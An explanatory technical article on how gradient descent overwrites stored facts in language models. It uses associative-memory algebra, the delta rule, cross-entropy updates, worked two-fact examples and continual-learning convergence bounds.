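# How gradient descent overwrites stored facts when it learns new ones

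## What does it mean for a weight matrix to store a fact?

Catastrophic forgetting is a neural network's sudden loss of earlier learning when it is trained on new material. A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, arranged in matrices. Gradient descent changes these weights in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the error on the current examples. A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. It has no separate database of facts. If it can give the year of George Washington's birth, it does so using the same weights that produce all its other answers. A training step that corrects an answer about one person may therefore make an answer about another person wrong.

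Psychologists who used neural networks to model human memory were the first to encounter the problem. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes a 1989 experiment in which McCloskey and Cohen trained a network on the 17 sums that add one to a digit from one to nine, in either order, until it answered all of them correctly. They then trained it on the 17 sums that add two. Within five trials on the new sums, accuracy on the old ones fell from 100% to 20%. It was 1% after ten trials and zero by trial 15. In *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, Ratcliff (1990) trained several multilayer networks on items one after another, and they also rapidly lost well-learned items as they learned new ones. None of the variants he tried, including one with memory learned in advance, solved the problem. People forget too, but French cites an older experiment by Barnes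 and Underwood in which people lost a first list of word pairs only gradually while they learned a second.

French attributes this forgetting to the single set of shared weights, which also lets these networks generalise. One matrix is enough to show how a new fact can overwrite an old one when they share weights.

### A matrix as a memory

A fact such as "the capital of France is Paris" has two parts, what it is about and the answer. We can represent each part as a vector, a list of d numbers. The vector for "capital of France" is the key, k, and the vector for "Paris" is the value, v. Their outer product, vkᵀ, is a matrix whose entry in row a and column b is the a-th number of v times the b-th number of k.

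This matrix already works as a memory for one fact. Multiplying it by any vector q gives

(vkᵀ)q = v(kᵀq),

which is the value v scaled by a single number, the inner product of k and q (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results). When both vectors have length one, the inner product equals the cosine of the angle between them: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they stand at right angles. So the matrix returns v for its own key, nothing for an unrelated key, and a faint copy of v for a key that resembles k somewhat. The inner product of two keys is their key overlap.

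To store n facts, add up their outer products:

W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + … + vₙkₙᵀ.

A matrix that returns a stored value when multiplied by the matching key is an associative memory. Asking W for fact number i gives

Wkᵢ = vᵢ(kᵢᵀkᵢ) + Σ vⱼ(kⱼᵀkᵢ), with the sum over all other facts j.

Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory*, call the two terms signal and noise. If the keys are orthonormal, meaning that each has length one and is perpendicular to all the others, then the signal is exactly vᵢ, the noise is zero, and recall is perfect. Otherwise, the output for one key also contains crosstalk, which is a scaled copy of the value of every other fact whose key overlaps with that key.

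For example, suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo have the keys (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), all of length one. Ada comes from Paris, which has the value (1, 0), and Ben and Cleo come from Rome, which has the value (0, 1). When the matrix stores only Ada's city, her key returns (1, 0), the value for Paris. Adding Ben changes the result for Ada's key to (1, 0.6), because the two keys overlap by 0.6. Adding Cleo changes it to (1, 1.2), so Rome now outweighs Paris. Ben's and Cleo's keys both return (0.6, 0.72), so the matrix gives the right city for them but the wrong one for Ada, even though neither addition was about her.

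Interference is the change in the answer to one key caused by storing another fact. Overwriting is interference strong enough that the matrix no longer gives the old answer. A language model scores each possible token by comparing the output vector with that token's vector, and it favours the token with the highest score. Ada's fact therefore survives as long as its margin, the score of the correct answer minus the score of its strongest competitor, stays above zero. In the example, storing Ben's fact lowers the margin from 1 to 0.4, which is interference without overwriting. The margin then falls to −0.2, so Ada's fact is overwritten.

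The amount of crosstalk depends on the keys. A d-dimensional space has only d mutually orthogonal directions, so a matrix that stores more than d facts cannot avoid crosstalk entirely. But random vectors in high dimensions are nearly orthogonal. Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, use the standard result that their overlap is of the order of 1/√d, or about 0.03 for 1,024 dimensions. Many small overlaps still add up. For n facts with random keys and values, Zhong and colleagues estimate the ratio of squared noise to squared signal at roughly n/d, so a hundred facts in a thousand dimensions give about a tenth. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, prove that a matrix can hold far more than d facts if the right token only has to score highest and no two facts share an answer. All of these estimates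 assume random keys. A trained network makes its own keys, and those of two similar people or questions may not be close to orthogonal.

Kohonen (1972), in *Correlation Matrix Memories*, used this construction to store pairs of a "key vector" and its associated data as a sum of products in a matrix. In the same year, Anderson (1972), in *A Simple Neural Network Generating an Interactive Memory*, developed a similar model from neuroscience. In it, one group of neurons projects to another, and the network forms a memory because each connection changes in proportion to the product of the activity at its two ends. Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025), in *Key-value memory in the brain*, count Kohonen's matrix among the earliest formal key-value memories. They also rewrite recall as a sum of all stored values, each weighted by the similarity between its key and the question, which makes crosstalk easy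 to see.

### From one matrix to a transformer

Current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers with two main parts each. The attention part moves information between positions in the text. The feed-forward part then processes each position separately, using two weight matrices with a simple non-linear function between them. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) pointed out that the feed-forward parts hold about two thirds of a transformer's weights and have almost exactly the form of a key-value memory. The first matrix compares the input with each of its rows and produces one coefficient per row, and the non-linear function sets negative coefficients to zero. The second matrix holds one output vector per coefficient, and the feed-forward part returns the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by its coefficient.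 Geva and colleagues call the rows of the first matrix keys and the output vectors values.

The algebra holds for any network of this shape, trained or not, so the evidence for storage comes from what the rows respond to. Geva and colleagues took a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, sampled 160 of its 65,536 keys, and collected the 25 text fragments that produced the largest coefficients for each. Graduate students in language processing found at least one pattern in every key's fragments, and 3.6 on average. One key responded to fragments that end in "base" or "bases" in a military sense, another to fragments about television shows. The values were harder to interpret. In the upper layers, the token that a value vector scored highest matched the actual next token of its key's top fragment in at most 3.5% of cases, though that is far above the 0.0004% expected by chance.

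These results support the view that the layer works as a memory, but they don't show that each row stores one fact. The patterns were phrase endings and topics, and seldom anything like a birthplace. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 memories in a layer, and in at least 68% of the examples the layer's top prediction differed from the top prediction of every individual memory. Such a layer stores each fact across many rows that it also uses for many other facts.

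Geva and colleagues use "key" to mean a fixed row of weights, whereas in the formula for W the key is the vector that arrives at the matrix. The two accounts fit together if we look only at the layer's second matrix, which multiplies the list of coefficients just as W multiplies k. That list is then the key for whatever the input is about. Since no coefficient is negative, any two inputs that activate even one memory in common have keys with a positive overlap. When each input activates hundreds of memories, some sharing is hard to avoid.

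Bietti and colleagues reach the same picture by analysing training. For a single matrix between fixed input and output vectors, they prove that gradient descent on the usual prediction loss produces a scaled copy of the matrix's starting values plus a weighted sum of outer products of output and input vectors. This is the formula for W with a weight on each pair. They then study a simplified two-layer transformer on character sequences modelled on Shakespeare. Most of its parts are frozen at random values, and its feed-forward part is one linear matrix. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) explicitly links this matrix to Geva's reading, with the current character as the key and a value that encodes the probabilities of the characters that may follow it. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) shows more generally that any linear layer trained by gradient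 descent is equivalent to its initial matrix plus a key-value memory. The keys are the inputs the layer received in training and, as Gershman and colleagues explain, the values are the error signals that came with them.

Nichani and colleagues study the version of this model that comes closest to storing facts in the ordinary sense. In their synthetic task, a prompt contains a subject and a relation, such as a country and the word "capital", among irrelevant tokens, and the transformer must produce the correct answer. They prove that a single-layer transformer can solve the task perfectly by using its matrices as associative memories. The proof does not show that large models have learned this solution, though a single gradient step on a simple loss is enough to produce the basic matrix W.

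The associative memory is a well-supported model of the network, but it leaves out some important parts, including the step from words to keys. Bietti and colleagues note that when a linear memory receives the sum of two inputs, it returns the sum of their two outputs. If the key for "capital of France" were merely the vector for "France" plus the vector for "capital", the matrix could only return something about France plus something about capitals, and could not store an answer specific to the pair. Earlier, non-linear parts of the network have to produce a key for the pair. Training changes the weights in those parts too, so in a real model the keys move while the matrix changes. The formula for W assumes the keys are fixed, so it describes one source of damage, and only experiments on whole networks can show how much of the total damage that source explains.

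### How researchers test for lost facts

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge and varied collection of text, where any widely known fact appears many times, mixed in with other text. In fine-tuning, developers train the pretrained model further on a much smaller dataset, for instance to teach it a task or add recent information. This dataset normally doesn't include the pretraining text. Pretraining comes first, like the ones addition facts in McCloskey and Cohen's experiment, and fine-tuning comes second, like the twos.

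Real facts are poor test material because an experimenter rarely knows whether a given fact was in the pretraining text, how often it appeared, or whether a supposedly new fact is new to the model. Many controlled studies therefore use synthetic biographies, which are short texts about invented people whose birth date, birthplace, university or employer a program picks at random. A model can't guess the employer from an invented name, so if it answers correctly more often than chance, it must have learned the employer from the training text. The experimenter can train a model on one group of people, fine-tune it on a second group, and then test it again on the first. They can also vary one thing at a time, such as the number of new people or how closely their names resemble the old ones.

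Because of this control, the size of a loss measured on random biographies may not carry over to material in which new facts follow from patterns the model already has. French reports that when McRae and Hetherington pretrained networks on random samples from highly structured domains, catastrophic interference disappeared from later learning. Random biographies deliberately lack most of that structure. They share a set of questions, but one person's answers don't help predict another's.

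In everyday talk about chatbots, "hallucination" covers any fluent false statement. In studies of fine-tuning, it usually means a wrong answer to a question that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning. The experimenter therefore has to ask the model the same questions before and after, and exclude those it got wrong the first time. A model can hallucinate in this sense whether or not some trace of the fact remains in its weights. Nichani and colleagues use the word for an early stage of training in which their model has not yet learned the right answers and responds from the relation alone, so when asked for the capital of any country, it offers capitals in general.

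## What does one gradient step on a new fact do to the old ones?

In the formula for W, every fact contributes its full outer product vkᵀ, regardless of what the matrix already returns for that key. Researchers call this a Hebbian write, after the psychologist Donald Hebb. Gradient descent instead uses the error, so it writes only the missing part of the answer. This makes it more accurate on the fact being trained but doesn't protect the other facts in the matrix.

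### The update for squared error

Suppose the matrix should return v for the key k but currently returns Wk. The difference, v − Wk, is the residual. A common measure of the error is the squared loss, half the sum of the squares of the residual's entries:

L = ½‖v − Wk‖².

Gradient descent needs to know how L responds to each weight. The weight in row a and column b affects only the a-th output, and it does so in proportion to the b-th entry of the key. The derivative of L with respect to that weight is therefore minus the a-th entry of the residual times the b-th entry of k. Gradient descent moves the weight the opposite way, scaled by a small positive number η, the learning rate. Writing all these changes as one matrix gives

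ΔW = η(v − Wk)kᵀ.

This is the delta rule, which Widrow and Hoff published in 1960. It has the same outer-product form as the Hebbian write, with the residual in place of the value. Melchior and Wiskott (2019), in *Hebbian-Descent*, interpret it as the difference between two Hebbian writes. The first adds the target answer, and the second removes the answer the matrix already gives. When the two answers are the same, the writes cancel and the weights don't change.

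Irie and Gershman (2025), in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, compare the Hebbian and delta rules by storing the same pair twice in an empty memory, using a key of length one. After two Hebbian writes, the matrix returns 2v instead of v. The delta rule, with η = 1, stores v the first time and changes nothing the second time. Irie and Gershman also show that the Hebbian write is itself a gradient step, on the loss −vᵀWk. That loss has no minimum, because scaling up the output in the direction of v always lowers it, so repeated Hebbian writes never settle.

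The difference between Hebb's rule and the error-correcting rule matters most when keys overlap. Melchior and Wiskott trained a one-layer network on four input-output pairs, two of them identical, and repeated the updates 300 times. With Hebb's rule, the network gave the right output only for the duplicated pair. With the error-correcting rule, it learned the whole set. When they replaced the duplicate with inputs that merely overlapped, Hebb's rule again got one pattern right and the error-correcting rule got all four. Gradient descent can thus remove crosstalk between facts that are trained together, but problems start when the old facts are no longer in the training data.

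### What the step does to other keys

To find the effect on an old key, multiply the weight change by it:

ΔW k_old = η (v − Wk)(kᵀk_old).

The step changes the answer to an old key by the learning rate times the residual times the overlap between the old and new keys. The residual is a vector that sets the direction of the change, which is the same for every old fact. The overlap is a number that differs from one old fact to the next. If the old key is at right angles to the new one, its answer doesn't change, however large the residual.

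Hartl, Zólyomi and colleagues (2026), in *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention*, write that key overlap alone controls interference under both the Hebbian write and the delta rule. They study language models that write to a temporary memory matrix while processing a text, but the same algebra applies here. Key overlap does determine which old answers change, but the size of the change also depends on what the rule writes. They propose an alternative that corrects only one number, the strength vᵀWk of the link between a key and a value. Interference with another stored link then scales with the overlap of the two values as well as that of the two keys, so a difference in either can reduce the interference. The drawback is that one key can hold several perpendicular values at once, and the matrix returns their sum. When a key's old value is out of date, the delta rule replaces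 it, but the alternative may keep it alongside the new one.

We can follow the damage step by step using two facts whose values are single numbers. The old fact has the key k₁ = (1, 0) and the value 1, and the matrix W = (1, 0) stores it perfectly. The new fact has the key k₂ = (0.6, 0.8) and the value −1. Both keys have length one, and their overlap is 0.6.

Before any training on the new fact, the matrix returns 0.6 for k₂, which is crosstalk from the old fact. The residual is −1 − 0.6 = −1.6. With a learning rate of 0.5, the first step adds 0.5 × (−1.6) × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.48, −0.64) to W. Each further step halves the remaining residual:

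| Steps on the new fact | W | Answer to the new key (wanted: −1) | Answer to the old key (wanted: 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 0.6 | 1 |
| 1 | (0.52, −0.64) | −0.2 | 0.52 |
| 2 | (0.28, −0.96) | −0.6 | 0.28 |
| 3 | (0.16, −1.12) | −0.8 | 0.16 |
| Limit | (0.04, −1.28) | −1 | 0.04 |

The first step does half the damage to the old fact, because the residual is largest at the start. By the time the model fits the new fact, recall of the old one has fallen from 1 to 0.04.

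A smaller learning rate would cause the same forgetting over more steps. Every step adds a multiple of k₂, so W can move only along one line, and training ends where that line reaches a matrix that returns −1 for k₂. For a key of length one, each step closes a fraction η of the gap to the correct answer. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, the 2021 paper that brought the delta rule into this family of language models, calls that fraction the "write-strength" and has the model choose it for each new pair. At η = 1, the answer is correct after one step. Between 1 and 2, each step overshoots but the answer still converges, and above 2 the error grows.

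A Hebbian write of the same new fact would give W = (0.4, −0.8). The old answer would be 0.4, better than under the delta rule, but the new answer would be −0.4 instead of −1. A second write would take the old answer to −0.2 and the new one to −1.4, overshooting the target. The Hebbian rule does less harm at first only because it has not yet fully stored the new fact.

### Room for both facts

The matrix W = (1, −2) returns 1 for k₁ and 0.6 − 1.6 = −1 for k₂. It stores both facts exactly, so the old fact did not disappear for lack of room. More generally, Hartl and colleagues note that a matrix whose keys have d entries can store d value vectors exactly if the keys are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. The keys need not be perpendicular.

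Training on the new fact alone does not lead to this matrix, (1, −2), because the loss does not depend on the old key. Many matrices return −1 for k₂, and all have the same squared loss on that fact. Gradient descent ends at the one closest to its starting point, (1, 0). That matrix is (0.04, −1.28), at a distance of 1.6, whereas (1, −2) is at a distance of 2. The smallest weight change that fits the new fact therefore does not preserve the old answer. To preserve it, W would have to move at right angles to k₁, straight down from (1, 0) to (1, −2). The gradient for the new fact instead points along k₂, which has a component of 0.6 along k₁.

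Gradient descent can find (1, −2) if the old fact stays in training. Starting from (0.04, −1.28), one full step on the old fact restores its answer to 1 but pulls the new answer from −1 to −0.42. Another full step on the new fact restores its answer to −1 and lowers the old answer only to 0.65. Each round multiplies the remaining error by 0.36, the square of the overlap, until both facts fit. Hartl and colleagues trace full steps of this kind to Kaczmarz, who in 1937 described a method for solving linear equations by satisfying one at a time. The method works only if it keeps returning to every equation, and fine-tuning usually doesn't return to the old facts.

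### The general result for two facts

Let both keys have length one, let their overlap be c, and let W = v₁k₁ᵀ store only the old fact. For the new key, the matrix returns cv₁, so the residual is v₂ − cv₁. Training until the new fact fits adds the whole residual times k₂ᵀ, and the answer to the old key becomes

v₁ + c(v₂ − cv₁) = (1 − c²)v₁ + cv₂.

With c = 0.6, v₁ = 1 and v₂ = −1, this is 0.64 − 0.6 = 0.04, as in the table. The step adds c times the new value to the old answer and subtracts c² times the old value. The subtraction occurs because the matrix had returned c times the old value for the new key, and removing that error also removes part of the old value from the answer to the old key.

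When the overlap is small, nearly all the damage comes from adding the new value. At c = 0.1, the old answer keeps 99% of its own value and gains 10% of the new one. With opposite values, as in the example, the old answer changes sign once c exceeds about 0.62, so an overlap of 0.6 is just short of overwriting it. If the two keys are identical, c is 1 and the old answer becomes v₂, which is the right result when the new fact corrects an outdated answer to the same question.

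If c = 0, the formula returns v₁, whatever the new value is. For example, a new fact with key (0, 1) and value −1 would give W = (1, −1) and leave the old answer at 1.

The old answer also stays the same when the new value equals what the matrix already returns for the new key, which is 0.6 in the example. The residual is then zero, so no weight changes, and the formula gives (1 − c²)v₁ + c²v₁ = v₁. A Hebbian write would still add 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) to the weights and raise the old answer from 1 to 1.36.

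A new fact can have a residual even when its right answer is the same as the old one's. If the new value is 1, like the old one, the matrix's output for k₂ is still 0.4 too low, and training raises the old answer to 1.24. This is an error under a squared loss, but in a model that picks the answer with the highest score it would do no harm, and might even make the old fact safer.

If the matrix stores other facts besides the old one, the unsimplified expression, v₁ plus c times the residual, still applies whatever the matrix returned for the new key before the step.

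### The same step with cross-entropy

A language model's training text supplies only the correct next token, not a target vector. Each possible answer y has an output vector, u_y, and its score for the key k is s_y = u_yᵀWk. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The cross-entropy loss is −log p_a, where p_a is the probability the model gives to the correct answer a.

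Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, derive the gradient step for this loss. If a score rises slightly, the loss changes at the rate p_y for a wrong answer and p_a − 1 for the correct one. Each score in turn changes with the weights at the rate u_ykᵀ. Multiplying the two rates, adding up over all answers and reversing the sign gives

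ΔW = η(u_a − ū)kᵀ,

where ū is the average of all output vectors, each weighted by its current probability. The step writes the correct answer's vector minus the predicted average, times the key. The difference u_a − ū does the job of the residual. It is large when the model expected something else, and it shrinks towards zero as the model becomes sure of the right answer.

The form matches the delta rule because the slope of the softmax cancels out of the gradient, as Melchior and Wiskott explain. With a squared loss on the probabilities, that slope would remain as an extra factor. A confidently wrong output sits where the curve is almost flat, so it would receive only a tiny correction instead of the full-sized one it gets with cross-entropy.

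For an old key, the step changes the score of any answer y by

η × u_yᵀ(u_a − ū) × kᵀk_old.

Kaplan and colleagues call the middle factor the answer side and the last one the key overlap. The answer side depends on the new fact and on which candidate is being scored. It determines how large the push is and whether it raises or lowers that candidate's score. The key overlap determines which old facts receive the push. In one of their examples, the training data places an invented town, Bergadena, in Greece. The step raises the score of "Greece" for Bergadena, and also for Milan to the extent that the two keys overlap. Teaching the model that a place called Loc_fcfb46ee is in Greece can involve just as large a push, but it barely changes the score for Milan if a random identifier has a key unlike that of any real city.

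The average ū also affects old facts. Suppose the model's first guess for Bergadena is Italy, because the name sounds Italian. Then ū contains a large share of the vector for "Italy", and the step subtracts it. Milan loses some of its score for "Italy" and gains some for "Greece", and both changes reduce its margin. This is the counterpart of the c² loss under squared error. An old fact is exposed to both changes when the model's wrong guess about the new fact came from the old one.

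The two-fact example carries over if there are only two possible answers, A with the output vector 1 and B with −1. The old fact's answer is A and the new fact's is B. The matrix initially returns 0.6 for k₂, which the softmax turns into a 77% probability for A. The average output vector ū is then 0.54, so the first step writes −1.54 times the key, close to the −1.6 under the squared loss.

With the same keys and starting matrix, the two losses give different results later in training. Squared-error training stops when the answer to k₂ reaches −1, and the old answer is then still barely correct at 0.04. Under cross-entropy, an output of −1 corresponds to a probability of 88% for B, so the loss is still positive and training continues. When the probability of B for the new key passes about 89%, the old answer turns negative and the model answers B to the old question as well. At 95%, the old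 answer is −0.24.

### What the derivation assumes

Like the formula for W, both formulas assume fixed keys. They also assume that training changes only W. If the keys change, the overlap between an old key and a new one can change too.

A real model also stores each fact across several layers, each of which receives its own version of the key. Kaplan and colleagues extend their result to this case by applying the same formula to each layer and adding up the effects, weighted by each layer's contribution to the final score. Interference then depends on the overlaps at all of these layers, and their bound on the random part of the disturbance still rises with each overlap. However, they do not determine the weights, and they describe the account as qualitative. It can rank new facts by how much forgetting they should cause, but it cannot predict the amount.

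The formula also assumes plain gradient descent on one example. Models usually train on batches, which average the outer products of several facts. Many developers use optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the step for each weight according to the size of its recent gradients. The resulting change is no longer an exact multiple of the new key, so it may alter the output even for an old key at right angles to the new one.

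## How does the damage add up when many facts are learned in sequence?

Fine-tuning usually makes repeated passes over hundreds or thousands of new facts until the model answers most of them correctly. In a linear memory, we can calculate the final weights, and how much of an old fact remains in them, without following the individual training steps.

### Training to convergence is a projection

As in the two-fact example, gradient descent ends at the matrix closest to its starting point that stores all the new facts, however many there are. If the columns of K are the N new keys and the columns of V are their values, a matrix W′ stores all the new facts when W′K = V. Every gradient step adds a column vector times the transpose of a new key, so the rows of the total change, W′ − W, are weighted sums of the new keys.

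Now take any other matrix W″ that also stores the new facts. The difference W″ − W′ returns zero for every new key, so its rows are perpendicular to all the new keys, and therefore to the change that training made. By Pythagoras's theorem, W″ is further from W than W′ is. Training on the new facts alone therefore takes the weights to the nearest matrix that fits them. Mathematicians call such a move a projection. If the new keys are linearly independent, it has the formula

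W′ = W + (V − WK)K⁺, where K⁺ = (KᵀK)⁻¹Kᵀ.

This is the single-fact step with all the residuals in one matrix, and the factor (KᵀK)⁻¹ corrects for the overlaps among the new keys.

Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, apply this projection repeatedly. Their linear model fits one task (a batch of facts) to convergence and then the next, without access to the earlier data. They assume that some matrix W* fits all the tasks at once. We can then replace V with W*K, and the formula becomes

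W′ − W* = (W − W*)(I − KK⁺),

where I is the identity matrix. Multiplying by KK⁺ keeps only the part of a vector that is a weighted sum of the new keys. Fitting a task deletes that part of the error W − W* and leaves the rest alone, so the distance to W* never grows, whatever the order of the tasks. The old answers can still get worse, because they depend on the direction of the remaining error as well as its length.

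When each task is a single fact, sequential training is Kaczmarz's 1937 method, with each fact as one equation in the unknown weights. Dereziński and Dong (2026), in *How AI settled the complexity of the oldest SGD algorithm*, describe this method as the earliest published example of stochastic gradient descent (gradient descent on one example or a small batch at a time), predating the 1951 paper that is usually credited as the first. When each task has several facts, sequential training is the "block" version of the method.

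### Going back to the old fact

The alternating full steps in the two-fact example are Kaczmarz steps. This table follows them towards (1, −2), the matrix that stores both facts.

| Fact just fitted | W | Old answer (wanted: 1) | New answer (wanted: −1) | Distance from (1, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.6 | 2 |
| New | (0.04, −1.28) | 0.04 | −1 | 1.2 |
| Old | (1, −1.28) | 1 | −0.42 | 0.72 |
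| New | (0.65, −1.74) | 0.65 | −1 | 0.43 |
| Old | (1, −1.74) | 1 | −0.79 | 0.26 |
| New | (0.88, −1.91) | 0.88 | −1 | 0.16 |

Each fit, even the one that nearly destroys the old fact, multiplies the distance by 0.6, the overlap of the two keys. A cycle has two fits, so it multiplies the distance by 0.36, and repeating the cycle restores the old fact.

The repair takes longer when the keys are more alike. For two keys with overlap c and the values 1 and −1, the error on the old fact after the n-th fit of the new one is c²ⁿ⁻¹(1 + c). This error drops below 0.1 after four fits of the new fact at an overlap of 0.6, and after 15 at 0.9. *Mathematics of Data Science*, a 2026 textbook, similarly explains that the classical Kaczmarz method is slow on highly correlated equations because each projection moves the estimate only a little.

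Evron and colleagues reach a different conclusion about similarity. They measure forgetting as the average squared error on the tasks seen so far. For two single-fact tasks after one pass, their bound is ½c²(1 − c²), where c is the cosine of the angle between the keys. This is zero when the keys are identical or perpendicular and largest when they are 45 degrees apart. After ten cycles, the bound is largest at about 13 degrees. For tasks with several facts, they prove that one pass causes no forgetting, whatever the answers, only if every principal angle between the tasks (the generalisation of the angle between two keys) is 0 or 90 degrees.

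In the two-fact example, by contrast, the damage after one pass is c(1 + c), which grows until the keys coincide. The results differ because Evron and colleagues assume a W* of length at most one, so nearly identical keys must have nearly identical values. The shortest matrix that returns 1 and −1 for two keys with overlap c has a squared length of 2/(1 − c), which grows without limit as the keys converge. Similar keys are harmless if their answers are also similar, as with two neighbouring towns in the same country. Two people with similar names and unrelated employers are closer to the two-fact example.

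### Many new facts with random keys

An overlap of 0.6 is large. New facts may instead overlap each old fact only slightly, and then the question is how much many slight overlaps do together. Multiplying the projection formula by an old key k gives

W′k = Wk − WKK⁺k + VK⁺k.

The first term is the old answer, v. The second removes what the matrix returned along the new keys. Suppose the N new keys point in independent random directions in d dimensions, with N below d. KK⁺ then projects onto N of the d dimensions. Because the directions are random, this projection returns, on average, N/d times the vector it multiplies. The second term is therefore (N/d)v on average, and the old answer keeps a fraction 1 − N/d of its signal. With 100 new facts in 1,000 dimensions, it keeps 90%.

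Two special cases agree with this. For a single new fact, the earlier formula gave a loss of c², the squared overlap, which averages 1/d for two random directions. When N reaches d, the new facts determine every weight and none of the old signal survives. The fraction varies little from one draw of keys to another. If the matrix initially held only the old fact, the standard deviation at N = 100 is about 0.013.

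The third term, VK⁺k, is noise from the new values. If these are independent random vectors of length one, the noise has an average squared length close to N/(d − N), or 0.11 in the example, which makes it about a third as long as an original value. But only a small part of it points towards any one wrong answer. If the values also have 1,000 dimensions, the noise typically raises or lowers a wrong answer's score by only about 0.01, so the old fact keeps a large margin.

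This calculation assumes that training fits all the new facts together. Suppose training instead fits each new fact exactly once, in order, and never returns to it. Each fit then leaves an average fraction 1 − 1/d of the old signal, so N fits leave (1 − 1/d)ᴺ. That is 90.5% for N = 100, almost the same as before, but the two procedures diverge as the number of facts grows:

| New facts (d = 1,000) | Fitted together to convergence: signal; squared noise | Each fitted once, in order: signal; squared noise | Hebbian writes: signal; squared noise |
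|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.90; 0.11 | 0.90; 0.10 | 1; 0.10 |
| 500 | 0.50; 1.00 | 0.61; 0.39 | 1; 0.50 |
| 900 | 0.10; 9.1 | 0.41; 0.59 | 1; 0.90 |

Fitting 900 facts together leaves the old fact with a signal of 0.1 and noise of length 3. The noise moves a typical competitor's score by about 0.1, as much as the remaining signal, so among thousands of possible answers some wrong one will almost certainly score higher than the right one. The damage is so large because, when the number of keys approaches the number of dimensions, some weighted sums of keys are nearly zero, and returning the exact value for every key takes very large weights. A single pass avoids such large weights, but the later new facts also partly overwrite the earlier ones.

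### Forgetting curves of older learning rules

In the table, Hebb's rule does the least harm to the old fact. It never subtracts anything, so the signal stays at 1, and the noise grows at the same rate for facts of every age. Forgetting is therefore not gradual. Once the matrix holds too many facts, it starts to lose old and recent ones alike, unless something such as weight decay (a steady shrinking of all the weights) removes the oldest.

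The good result also depends on the random keys having almost no overlap. If each entry of a key is 0 or 1 with equal probability, two keys scaled to length one overlap by about 0.5, and 100 Hebbian writes with random values add noise with a squared length of 25 instead of 0.1. Subtracting the average input from every key, which Melchior and Wiskott call centring, brings the typical overlap back to about zero.

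One study compared four learning rules in single-layer networks: Hebb's rule, the covariance rule (a variant that can also weaken connections), gradient descent and Hebbian-descent, which the study introduced. Hebbian-descent is gradient descent without the slope of the output function. Centring helped all four. When training ran for several passes, Hebbian-descent and gradient descent did about equally well. When the network saw each pattern only once, Hebbian-descent did much better than the others. It was also the only rule that forgot gradually without added weight decay, and only with centring. With a linear output and squared error, Hebbian-descent and gradient descent are the same rule, so this advantage comes from output functions that flatten out.

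Melchior and Wiskott report that forgetting followed a power law, in which loss slows down as a memory ages. The random-key estimate for a single pass gives an exponential curve, because every new fact removes the same fraction, 1/d, of what is left. The difference may arise because real patterns use some directions less than others, so the part of a memory that lies along rarely used directions would fade more slowly.

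### How much the order matters

When keys are not random, the order of the facts can determine how much survives. Evron and colleagues prove that if a model trains on each task only once, forgetting can come arbitrarily close to its maximum. Suppose the keys are two-dimensional, starting at (1, 0) and turning by one degree per fact until the 91st key is (0, 1). Each value is the sine of its key's angle, so the values rise from 0 to 1. The matrix (0, 1) stores all 91 facts exactly.

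Suppose gradient descent now fits the facts one after another, starting from zero. Each projection multiplies the error's length by the cosine of one degree, which barely shortens it, but turns it by one degree to keep it perpendicular to the latest key. After the last fact, the error has turned through a right angle and is still 98.6% of its original length. The matrix is now (0.986, 1), and it returns 0.986 for the first key instead of 0. Training on the first and last facts alone would have caused no forgetting, because their keys are perpendicular. The intermediate facts caused it by gradually turning the error. Averaged over all 91 facts, the squared error is about 0.49. The construction by Evron and colleagues brings this average closer to 1 by placing most tasks near the first one.

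Repeating the tasks rules out this outcome. Evron and colleagues show that when M tasks repeat in a fixed cycle, the worst-case forgetting after t fits is at most M²/√t and at least a constant times M²/t. The upper bound is weak. For ten tasks, it falls below the maximum of 1 only after 1,000 cycles. But it holds for any data, and no such bound exists for the distance to W*. *Tight Convergence Bounds for the Classical Kaczmarz Method* (2026) gives a family of examples in which the cyclic method converges arbitrarily slowly. With two tasks, convergence is slow when the keys are nearly parallel, but a matrix that answers one question correctly then answers the other almost correctly.

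If training instead draws the next task at random each time, the 2022 bound is 9(d − r)/t, where r is the average number of independent facts per task. This bound doesn't depend on the number of distinct tasks, but it does depend on the dimension d, which is very large in modern networks. Evron, Levinstein and colleagues (2025), in *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back*, removed this dependence on dimension by proving that fitting a whole task to convergence equals one gradient step of size 1 on a modified loss. Their bound shrinks as 1/t^¼, so halving it takes 16 times as many tasks. They also proved that a random order prevents catastrophic forgetting in long sequences even if no task repeats. In the turning-key example, a random order would soon place two very different keys next to each other, and the second projection would remove most of the error.

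Levinstein, Attia and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Rates in Continual Linear Regression via Increasing Regularization*, reached the best possible rate, 1/t, with training that holds the weights closer to their previous values with each new task. The same rate took longer to prove for plain training. Attia and colleagues proved 1/√t, and Dereziński and Dong (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Randomized Kaczmarz and SGD with Greedy Step Size*, improved this to 1/t^¾. Dereziński and Dong then proved 1/t, using a main idea and proof supplied by two AI models, and checked the proof themselves. This was difficult because the bound had to hold for the final weights. A 1/t bound is easy to prove for the average of all the weights along the way. Schliserman and Koren (2026), in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime*, give a simpler proof with an explicit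 constant. For keys of length at most one, the expected forgetting, measured as half the squared error, is at most 10‖W*‖²/t.

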